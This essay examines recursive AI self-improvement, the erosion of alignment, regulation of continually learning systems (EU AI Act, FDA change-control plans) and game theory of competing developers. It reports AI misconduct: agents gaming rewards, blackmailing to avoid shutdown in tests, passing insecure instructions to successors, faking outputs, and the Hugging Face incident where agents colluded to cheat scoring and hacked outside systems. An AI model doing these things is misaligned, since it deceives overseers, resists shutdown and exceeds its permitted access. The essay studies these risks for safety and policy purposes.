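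Testing and rollback greatly improve the odds that safe behaviour lasts. If 1% of updates are harmful, tests catch nine out of ten of them, and the company undoes every one caught, only 0.1% of updates do lasting damage. The chance that safe behaviour survives 100 updates is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

Real updates are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that safe behaviour survives. Suppose there is an even chance that a company's training method is sound, with each update 99.99% reliable, or flawed, with each update 98% reliable. The average reliability is still about 99%, but the chance of surviving 100 updates rises to 56% because the failures are concentrated in the flawed method. If instead each update uses up some of the model's safety margin, the risk of failure grows over time. If that risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every update, the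 chance of surviving all 100 is only about 0.2%.

Selecting the updates that score highest can also make the tests unreliable. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of two proposed updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 20%. But if the riskier update scores higher because its shortcuts finish more tasks, a company that always picks the higher score gets 30%. The tests then miss exactly the faults that help an update pass, so a catch rate measured on ordinary faults would be too optimistic.

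Rollback also has limits, because restoring an agent's earlier weights does not delete notes it saved, tools it built, or another model that a different team trained on its records. Gong and colleagues therefore want companies to record where each change came from and what has used it since. They also want the system that proposes an update to have no power to approve it.

### Agents that learn bad habits from experience

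Bach and colleagues chose the training data themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that learn from their own work by retraining themselves, saving memories, making tools or reorganising the steps they follow. The researchers called the resulting harm "misevolution".

In one test, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved advice to itself about what had succeeded. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the saved advice. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights had not changed, so freezing a model's weights does not by itself prevent its behaviour from drifting.

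The decline was sometimes gradual and sometimes sudden. A model that set itself coding problems and trained on its solutions became steadily less safe over 200 steps, although the problems contained nothing harmful. A customer service agent behaved well for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Its safety collapsed by round 60. A monthly test would probably catch a gradual decline, but a sudden one could do a lot of harm between tests.

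The customer service agent was only trying to please people. In another scenario, an agent inferred from its records that patients liked reassurance, so it told someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Both agents learned the wrong lesson from a reward that usually went with good service, and neither had hidden aims. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same mechanism on a much larger scale.

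Reorganising the work also made behaviour less safe. An automatic search for better coding results settled on a procedure that wrote three answers and kept the best. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% because the procedure selected for detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request is usually more harmful.

The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models, agents created or used tools insecurely in 65.5% of tests on average, but there was no earlier score to compare this with, so the result doesn't show that they were getting worse.

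Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. Some of the tests used a few dozen hand-written cases, and the models were from 2025, so today's agents may do better. It would still be unwise to assume that a safe agent stays safe as its memory fills up.

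### What successors inherit

Gong and colleagues sort such failures into six overlapping types. They focus on failures that persist by affecting later versions of the system or how it chooses its next update.

| Type of risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | The system's working priorities move away from the intended ones | A research agent starts to prefer publishable findings to checking them |
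| Error accumulation | Later updates build on earlier mistakes | An inaccurate summary becomes the basis for several saved skills |
| Contaminated experience | False or hostile information gets into material the system reuses | An agent "remembers" a permission that nobody gave it |
| Erosion of safety properties | A safeguard weakens while performance improves | A model gets better at coding and worse at protecting private data |
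| Evaluator drift and biased selection | The standard for accepting updates changes, or was faulty all along | A judging model trained on the system's past work grows lenient towards it |
| Inheritance and spread | Unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems | A new model trained on an agent's records learns its shortcut |

Evaluator drift seems the most dangerous of these for a self-improving system because it can hide the other five. If the judge changes along with the system, scores may rise only because the judge has become more lenient. Gong and colleagues suggest rescoring saved versions of the system with both the old and the new judge, which would separate real improvement from changes in the judge. But an old judge may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, so a company would need to keep it and add others.

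In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for a self-improving system. Its gains must be real and lasting, it must continue to respect limits such as safety, security and privacy after each update, and people must remain able to understand, trace and correct its changes. A system could meet the first two requirements and fail the third. For example, it could improve steadily and behave well through changes that nobody could explain or undo, which would leave people dependent on it continuing to behave well.

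They also separate findings on recursive self-improvement from findings borrowed from related systems. They count a system as recursively self-improving only if it revises the procedure by which it improves and then uses the revised procedure. Most of the evidence comes from systems that don't meet this definition. Bach and colleagues studied ordinary training that people had arranged. Shao and colleagues studied agents that changed themselves, but most of those agents did not revise the procedure they used to do so.

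An experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), described by Pu and colleagues, comes much closer. It tested Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method for doing so. Some practice tasks were easiest to complete by skipping a standard security check on web connections. The first agent added a lasting instruction to skip the check, and later generations inherited it. These later agents wrote insecure code even for ordinary tasks, and further rounds of improvement on clean tasks did not stop this.

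This is direct evidence that a flaw can pass down a line of self-improving agents and outlive its cause. The flaw was in scaffold instructions, though, which a person could have read and deleted. The evidence for inheritance through weights is indirect. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through data that did not openly express it, and in which a hidden behaviour survived later safety training. Researchers introduced these traits deliberately, so the experiments are little help in estimating how often this would happen by accident.

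Pu and colleagues also found that researchers studying reused improvement methods look mainly at gains in ability, and less at whether safety limits and human intervention still work. So the central claim of premise 5, that recursive improvement would erode alignment, has had very little direct testing.

### Whether good training carries over

A system that prepares training data for its successor could pass on its faults through that data, so it matters how well people can screen it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training data Claude wrote on their instructions could pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned. Passing screening is therefore not enough to show that data is safe. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even aligned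 training data can cause misalignment.

Good behaviour can carry over too. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. According to the company's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test.

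Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training reduce misbehaviour. Training models directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved their scores on it but not in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. The model's own misbehaviour in the test fell to about zero, even though it hadn't practised resisting temptation itself in those conversations. Documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

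This is encouraging, because nobody can train a model on every situation it or its successors will meet. It also counts against the view that a system must learn deference case by case, as a narrow exception. But it does not show that the improvement would survive a long series of updates. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on specially written documents did not protect a model from the wider misalignment that can develop when it learns to cheat for rewards. Companies improve their models largely by rewarding success at tasks, so this is a likely way for good training to wear off.

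Removing one kind of misbehaviour also leaves others. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested leading models from six developers, including itself, in controlled simulations and again found harmful behaviour. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a subtler example, in which Claude gave lower odds that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans thinks that training a model to behave well in a narrow area may make it behave well more broadly, but that current methods are far from reliable enough for AGI.

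### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents pursuing an aim their developers did not intend is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the hacking test that led to it, OpenAI gave each agent software with a known weakness and asked it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a secret string of characters. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they could do.

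Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The main model involved was an internal research model that rarely gave up.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents then began leaving messages for one another, and within a week they had left more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out within four hours how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They spent much of their later effort making the cheating look legitimate, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find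 out how the scoring worked.

The agents attacked another company for information, but it could not have raised their scores because OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check.

Many of them recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that its goal was a solution. When another hesitated, a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. One agent that had failed at its task gave its notes on cheating to a newcomer with a larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. So an unintended aim outlasted individual agents without any change to their weights.

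Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

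The incident supports the first half of premise 5. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as training went on, and that the training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. Unlike the earlier hypothetical coding agent that learned to pass its tests by any available means, this example was real, and it arose from ordinary training for higher scores.

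It also shows how oversight can weaken. Agents had faked outputs in at least 96 of the about 1,300 records METR examined, or 7%. The fakes it found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program rather than people. But METR could not rule out having missed better fakes, and the records were so long that it had to rely heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI says an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was.

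The evidence for the second half of the premise, that people cannot correct such a system, is much weaker. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model's weights, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents tried to prevent this. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident plan beyond it. None of them retrained itself or built a successor, so the incident does not show self-improvement going wrong. METR's investigation covered one week in July and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

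In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. It does seem to be a major warning shot, but calling it possibly the last is a guess about how quickly models will improve, and we can't tell from the incident whether that guess is right.

### Having AI do the alignment research

Some evidence already supports the hope that AI can do alignment research fast enough to keep up with new models. For example, the Claude agents succeeded in the study of weak supervisors and stronger models.

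*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), an Anthropic study, is closer to what a company would need. Claude agents worked on ten known faults, such as deceiving users or flattering them. For each fault, an agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the result and tried again. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

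The study also had Claude Sonnet 5 apply the approach to a leading model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 training examples brought that version close to the released model's alignment scores. Published alignment training methods for downloadable models use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples. The result suggests that a company could repair known faults quickly after each update, which would improve the odds in the calculation above.

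But researchers already knew about each of those faults and had a test for it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that such tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the company did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training, which a self-improving system would undergo.

Checking the researchers' work is also difficult. The August study describes the problem of a method with a disguised step, such as secret use of the test data, getting past an automated reviewer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports an experiment with 11 AI safety projects whose code contained deliberate sabotage. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, where 1 means always rating sabotaged code as more suspicious than honest code and 0.5 is no better than guessing. People with AI help did slightly worse. An auditor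 this unreliable could reduce the risk of relying on a misaligned researcher but not make it small.

Conitzer points out that in the last two years leading models have developed several kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw. An automated researcher working through a list of known faults would not have looked for them. It might discover new faults, but people would still have to decide which behaviour counts as a fault, and do so as fast as the process runs. Conitzer also has the impression that the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

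Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not solve this. Conitzer compares such approvals to a judge's decision on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts the judge will often overrule the label, even though judges know the work well and the software is fairly simple. A researcher approving an AI's plan for aligning its more capable successor would be in a weaker position than the judge, with less experience and an adviser that may be much better at arguing.

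## Can law govern a system that changes after it is tested?

Rules that require a safety test depend on the product staying the same after it is tested. They work for a kettle, and fairly well for an AI model that isn't trained further after testing. But a system that keeps learning may behave differently within weeks, and even training on harmless material can weaken its safeguards. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which changes require a new test and who is responsible for detecting them.

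### A hospital model after a year of learning

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, wrote in Mint in October 2026 that he expects companies to sell models with basic skills that then learn from the workplace. A law firm's model would learn from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a draft. He worries that it might come to know what the law permits better than any general-purpose model does, and so become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals. He has a similar worry about hospitals.

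Suppose a hospital starts using such a model in January. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it answers doctors' questions about drugs. It has passed every required test. Each night it trains on that day's patient records and on the doctors' corrections. By December, four things have changed:

- It detects sepsis earlier in most patients, because it has learned from the hospital's own cases.
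- It misses more cases in young adults. Doctors order fewer blood tests for patients it does not flag, so some infections never get into the records, and the model learns that young adults rarely have sepsis.
- It no longer reliably refuses to explain how to kill a patient, because a year of medical training has eroded its safety training.
- It has learned which deaths the hospital tends not to investigate, so its answer to such a question would be more useful to a murderer.

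The January test results are still correct for the January model, but the model has since changed. The developer might have predicted some of these changes by training a copy on a year of old records from another hospital and testing the result. It could not have known what this hospital's staff would teach the model.

### Why computing thresholds miss the change

Many AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of computing operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

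training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which European law presumes that a model could pose risks to society as a whole. If the hospital's model is the same size and learns from a billion tokens of records during the year, that adds 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The increase is less than one part in 10,000, and a regulator can't learn anything about the four changes from it.

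Small models can also improve a lot while staying far below any threshold. Matthan points to SEAL, the MIT system that writes its own study notes. In one test, a model with a billion weights went from solving none of a set of visual puzzles to solving more than 70%. The researchers had chosen a few puzzles they knew a model of this size could learn to solve, so the result is weak evidence of how far such gains can go. But it shows that size and training computation can be a poor guide to what a model can do after further learning.

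Freezing a model's weights would not restore the value of the threshold, because a system can become more capable without any improvement to its base model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. A user can give the model more computing time for each answer, a developer can build a better scaffold or fine-tune the model for a narrow use, and an organisation can connect the model to resources its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have. A hospital's records could be one such resource.

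Goemans and most of the other contributors work at Google DeepMind, and the rest are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They argue that testers can no longer expect to find everything a model might do, because they can't try every scaffold or dataset that someone will later use. They suggest that testers instead ask the more modest question of what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. They would also add rules for other parts of the supply chain, including the companies that build products on a model, the permissions of AI agents, and the cloud services that run them.

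The main objection, which Goemans and colleagues discuss, is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. The most impressive results have mostly come from the best models. Goemans and colleagues agree that this is a good reason to keep testing new models before release. But this limit is less reassuring for continual learning, which changes the model itself. Their other proposals also have drawbacks. Monitoring cloud customers for misuse, for example, would be difficult when the customer is a hospital, because the cloud company would need access to confidential patient data or a reliable way to check it without reading it.

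### What counts as a new system in European law

The European Union's AI Act addresses systems that change. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants and many medical devices. The hospital's sepsis model would probably be one. Before such a system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

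*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a system needs another assessment after what the law calls a "substantial modification". This is a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one. If the hospital makes the change itself, it takes on the provider's legal duties.

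Under Recital 128 of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment. The sepsis model's provider could therefore declare in January that nightly training may change the detection rate within certain limits. The improvement in most patients would need no new assessment. The decline in young adults might need one, but only if the provider had set a limit for that group and was measuring it.

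The Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. A provider can avoid later assessments by describing the planned changes broadly, so the allowance will be only as strict as the assessors' review of the plans. Schnurr wants regulators to publish examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as they already have for medical software.

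Article 15 covers the feedback loop that hides sepsis in young adults. If a high-risk system keeps learning, its provider must design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data it uses later. The hospital could give blood tests to a random sample of patients the model had not flagged, so that the records would include some of the infections the model missed.

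The rules are harder to apply when several systems work together. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and the ward's alarm system uses that estimate to decide how readily to alert a nurse. A planned update complies with the rules and improves the estimates for elderly patients. But the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

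Schnurr also sees a gap in the rules for agents. A company that deliberately adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk task becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But an agent with access to the company's files and tools might begin doing such a task without anyone deciding that it should. The rule depends on a person having changed the system's purpose, so it may not cover this case.

The high-risk duties probably do not apply yet. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until late 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system. They had not formally adopted the delay when Schnurr wrote in June, but *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now shows amended wording, which suggests they have since adopted it. Until these duties begin, the hospital's patients depend mainly on the EU's existing law on medical devices.

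Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so these duties continue after release, which suits frequently updated models better than a single test would.

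Another organisation that modifies the model usually becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. To reach that threshold, the hospital would need over 5,000 times the computation it uses for learning in a year. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has examined deciding whether a modified model is a new one by measuring how far its behaviour has changed, which is a more sensible basis.

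### How American regulators approve changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has the most developed scheme for AI that changes after approval. Since December 2022, federal law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking permission each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, updated August 2025) describes the process for AI.

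1. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new patients to reduce false alarms. It states how often they will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a protocol for making each change. This covers where the new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn about it.
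3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. After approval, the manufacturer retrains the model and compares it with both the original and the most recent version, using data kept out of training. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out.
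6. If the new version passes, the manufacturer installs it, updates the device's instructions and monitors how it performs. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for restoring an earlier version.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device. In one FDA example, a manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change that was in its plan, but judges the results against a different standard from the one it had promised. It will need new approval, even though the FDA had accepted the change itself.

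Another of the agency's examples shows what the scheme could miss. A manufacturer retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. To advertise this new ability, the manufacturer must submit a new application. The requirement applies here because the manufacturer noticed the ability and wanted to sell it. Nobody would advertise the hospital model's knowledge of suspicious deaths, and a protocol that tested only sepsis detection would never reveal it.

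Manufacturers have already used the scheme. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The update had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and its developers checked that it was no worse for particular groups of patients. But Fibresolve is a locked model that does not learn during use, and the update was a planned new version that people had retrained.

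The scheme is also still uncommon. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found such a plan in only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had approved by the end of 2024. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports more recent research in which most manufacturers still did not use one. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and those on the market were generally locked. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic learning, preferably with firm limits on what can change, but little experience shows how well its approach would work for a model that trains every night.

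China's rules are stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the Chinese regulator does not allow medical devices to learn during use. If retraining makes a statistically significant difference to performance, the manufacturer must submit the new version for review. A ban on learning during use would have prevented all four changes at the hospital, including earlier detection of sepsis.

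The part of the hospital's model that answers questions about drugs fits the American scheme poorly, because nobody can list in advance everything that doctors might ask. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. One idea is to assess them somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. Another is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers might have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which does not set policy.

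### Models that stay inside the company

Medical law covers devices for sale, but recursive self-improvement would begin with unreleased models. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr warns that a broad reading of this exemption could undermine the law, while a narrow one would burden ordinary testing. It is not yet clear how far the exemption protects a company that uses a model intensively for its own research.

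California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their own models. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model might evade human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

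New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the California law closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Both laws would help a state learn that a company was handing more of its research to AI. But a company that updated its internal models every week would make a dozen changes between quarterly summaries, and neither law lets officials stop a model from working on its successor. Amodei's proposal would add that power, along with embedded evaluators who could see the changes as they happened.

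### Updates that leave the approved version intact

Another approach is to limit what an update can do to the model. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a certificate refers to one exact file and no longer describes it once ordinary training changes it.

The method uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 values. If three neighbouring values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. Training can move a working weight from 0.20 to 0.23, which slightly changes the model's behaviour, but the weight still rounds to 0.20. The method keeps every adjusted weight within the range that rounds to its original value. The update is stored in a separate file, so an operator can remove it and get back exactly the model that the regulator approved.

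Versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models learned between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts through small adjustments to billions of weights. But each update uses up some of the available room, and eventually the operator has to issue a new base file. Updates can also weaken other abilities. After a series of six, the score on a test of common-sense reasoning had fallen by 13.7 points.

Liu and colleagues say that the original model's safety results do not carry over to the updated one. One of their experiments shows why. They trained a model badly and then forced every weight back into its permitted range. The resulting model stayed within the limits but was useless, with a perplexity of about two million, compared with less than 30 for a working model. A limit on how far weights may move is therefore no substitute for testing behaviour. The method is still valuable because it guarantees an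 approved version to go back to.

### What each remedy would catch at the hospital

Continuous monitoring could detect the missed sepsis cases if the hospital followed up patients the model had not flagged. Waiting for staff to report harm would work less well. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event.

Monitoring is also slow to find rare failures. Suppose the model gives 20,000 answers a week, two of which are dangerous, and reviewers check 500 at random. They would have about a 5% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in any given week. They would need 14 weeks for an even chance, by which time the model would have given about 28 dangerous answers. If no user happened to ask how to kill a patient, monitoring would not reveal that the model had stopped refusing to answer, so testers would have to ask such questions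 themselves.

Re-testing after a set amount of change could include those questions, but the hospital needs to choose carefully which earlier version to compare each update with. Suppose the detection rate in young adults falls by one percentage point each month, and the rule requires a full test when the rate has changed by three points. If the hospital compares each monthly update with the previous one, it will never reach the limit, even though the rate will be 12 points lower after a year. Comparing each update with the approved version would trigger a full test after three months. The FDA's practice of comparing each version with the original as well as the latest one would avoid this mistake.

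The rule also needs a good measure of change. The amount of computation used and the distance the weights have moved are easy to record but indicate little about behaviour. Test scores are more useful, though they cover only what somebody thought to test. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found that few researchers were working on measurements good enough for regulators to use.

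With a log of every update and a copy of each version, investigators could find the night when the refusals began to fail and restore the version from the night before. This would limit the damage, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. Returning to January's model would also undo the improvement in sepsis detection, and the hospital might hesitate to give that up over a fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

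If a person had to approve every change, they would make 365 decisions a year. They could not read the changes in the weights and would mostly see accuracy going up. Approving changes in monthly batches would be more realistic, with the new version running on a separate computer until it had passed tests of both sepsis detection and refusals. Approval is more useful for changes to the scaffold, which a reviewer can read.

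Liability gives someone a reason to pay for all this. In Mint, Matthan compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ended at the customer's meter. He would require developers to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, the organisation using the model would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions it had taken. The hospital, which chooses what the model learns from and can see the results, would then have a strong reason to check how the model performs for young adults.

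The comparison with an electricity company is weaker when the model stops refusing requests it was trained to refuse. An AI developer designs the process by which its model learns, whereas an electricity company does not control how a customer's wiring changes. The developer also knows far more than a hospital about how safety training wears off, and making the hospital pay would not give it that knowledge.

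Europe's new Product Liability Directive seems fairer on this point. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for faults that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. Patients would still have to show that they were harmed, and a family may never learn that an earlier warning would have saved their relative.

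An AI company that uses its own model to build a successor is both the developer and the user, so under Matthan's rule it could not pass responsibility to a customer. But liability would begin only after the successor caused harm, and by then it might be very hard to trace the harm to an update several models earlier.

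## Would limits hold between competing companies and countries?

A national law limits only the developers it can be enforced against. If the United States made its companies wait before using a new model to build the next one, Chinese companies could carry on without waiting, and so could an American company that broke the rule without getting caught. Premise 7 is that only binding rules can prevent a disaster and that voluntary restraint will fail. Both claims depend on what a competitor gains by going ahead while others hold back.

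### Two players who can each start

At the event Conitzer attended in October, some people described RSI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Others thought the comparison was wrong, so Conitzer worked out when it holds.

In Conitzer's game, two companies or countries, A and B, each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts gains 1. Each RSI process also does expected damage d to each player, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. (Conitzer calls this r, but it is unrelated to the returns to research.) He first assumes that damage adds up, so two processes do 2d to each player. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

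| | d = 0.25 | d = 0.75 | d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 |
| Only A starts | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Only B starts | −0.25, 0.75 | −0.75, 0.25 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| Neither starts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When d is 0.25, both start and both are better off. When d is 0.75, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains 0.25 by starting, and the same is true of B, so they both start and each lose 0.5. When d is 1.5, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither should start even if the other does.

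Conitzer then makes the opposite assumption, that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. A second process then adds no damage. With d at 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| A holds back | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A should too. If B starts, A loses 1.5 by holding back but only 0.5 by starting too. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

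Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights candles anyway, the other can't save the house by going without them. He thinks the tenants would most likely end up in this absurd position through habit, because they have always lit tiny candles and now the shops sell only big ones.

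He suspects the truth lies between his two assumptions. If two processes together do 1.5 times the damage of one, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between about 0.67 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither side should start, regardless of what the other does. Two competitors could therefore move from one game to another just by changing their minds about the danger.

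### What regulation would have to do in each game

With d at 0.75, the two sides are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and promises will not hold without enforcement because each side gains 0.25 by breaking them. An expected penalty of more than 0.25 removes that incentive, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be above 0.5. A government can impose such a penalty on companies in its own country, so premise 7 is most convincing for domestic regulation. No court can impose one on the United States or China. If either broke an agreement, the other would have to penalise it, through sanctions or by restarting its own programme.

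In a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to be the first to start, so what each needs is confidence in the other. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. When damage does not add up, holding back is the better choice if

p > 1/d

If d is 1.5, each side has to be more than two-thirds sure the other will comply, but if d is 10, being 10% sure is enough. The worse both sides think the danger is, the less they need to trust each other. If both governments agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, even a fairly weak treaty might hold, and voluntary commitments could work if each side could see the other keeping them.

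When damage adds up and d is 1.5, fully informed players would stop without a law. The danger comes from a player who wrongly believes d is 0.25. Shared test results and incident reports would help more here than fines, though a law may be needed to make companies share them. If d is 0.25, a ban would make both sides worse off, which is roughly what many opponents of regulation believe.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily delayed training runs in 2026, which players in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma would not do. But the delays probably did little harm to either company, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a company had to give up its lead.

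### More players, unequal stakes and unknown damage

Restraint is harder in the real contest because it has more than two players. Suppose a company in the Stag Hunt with d at 1.5 has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back. The chance that all five hold back is 59%, below the two-thirds the company needs to hold back itself, so it should start. Having more players also makes mistakes more likely. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does.

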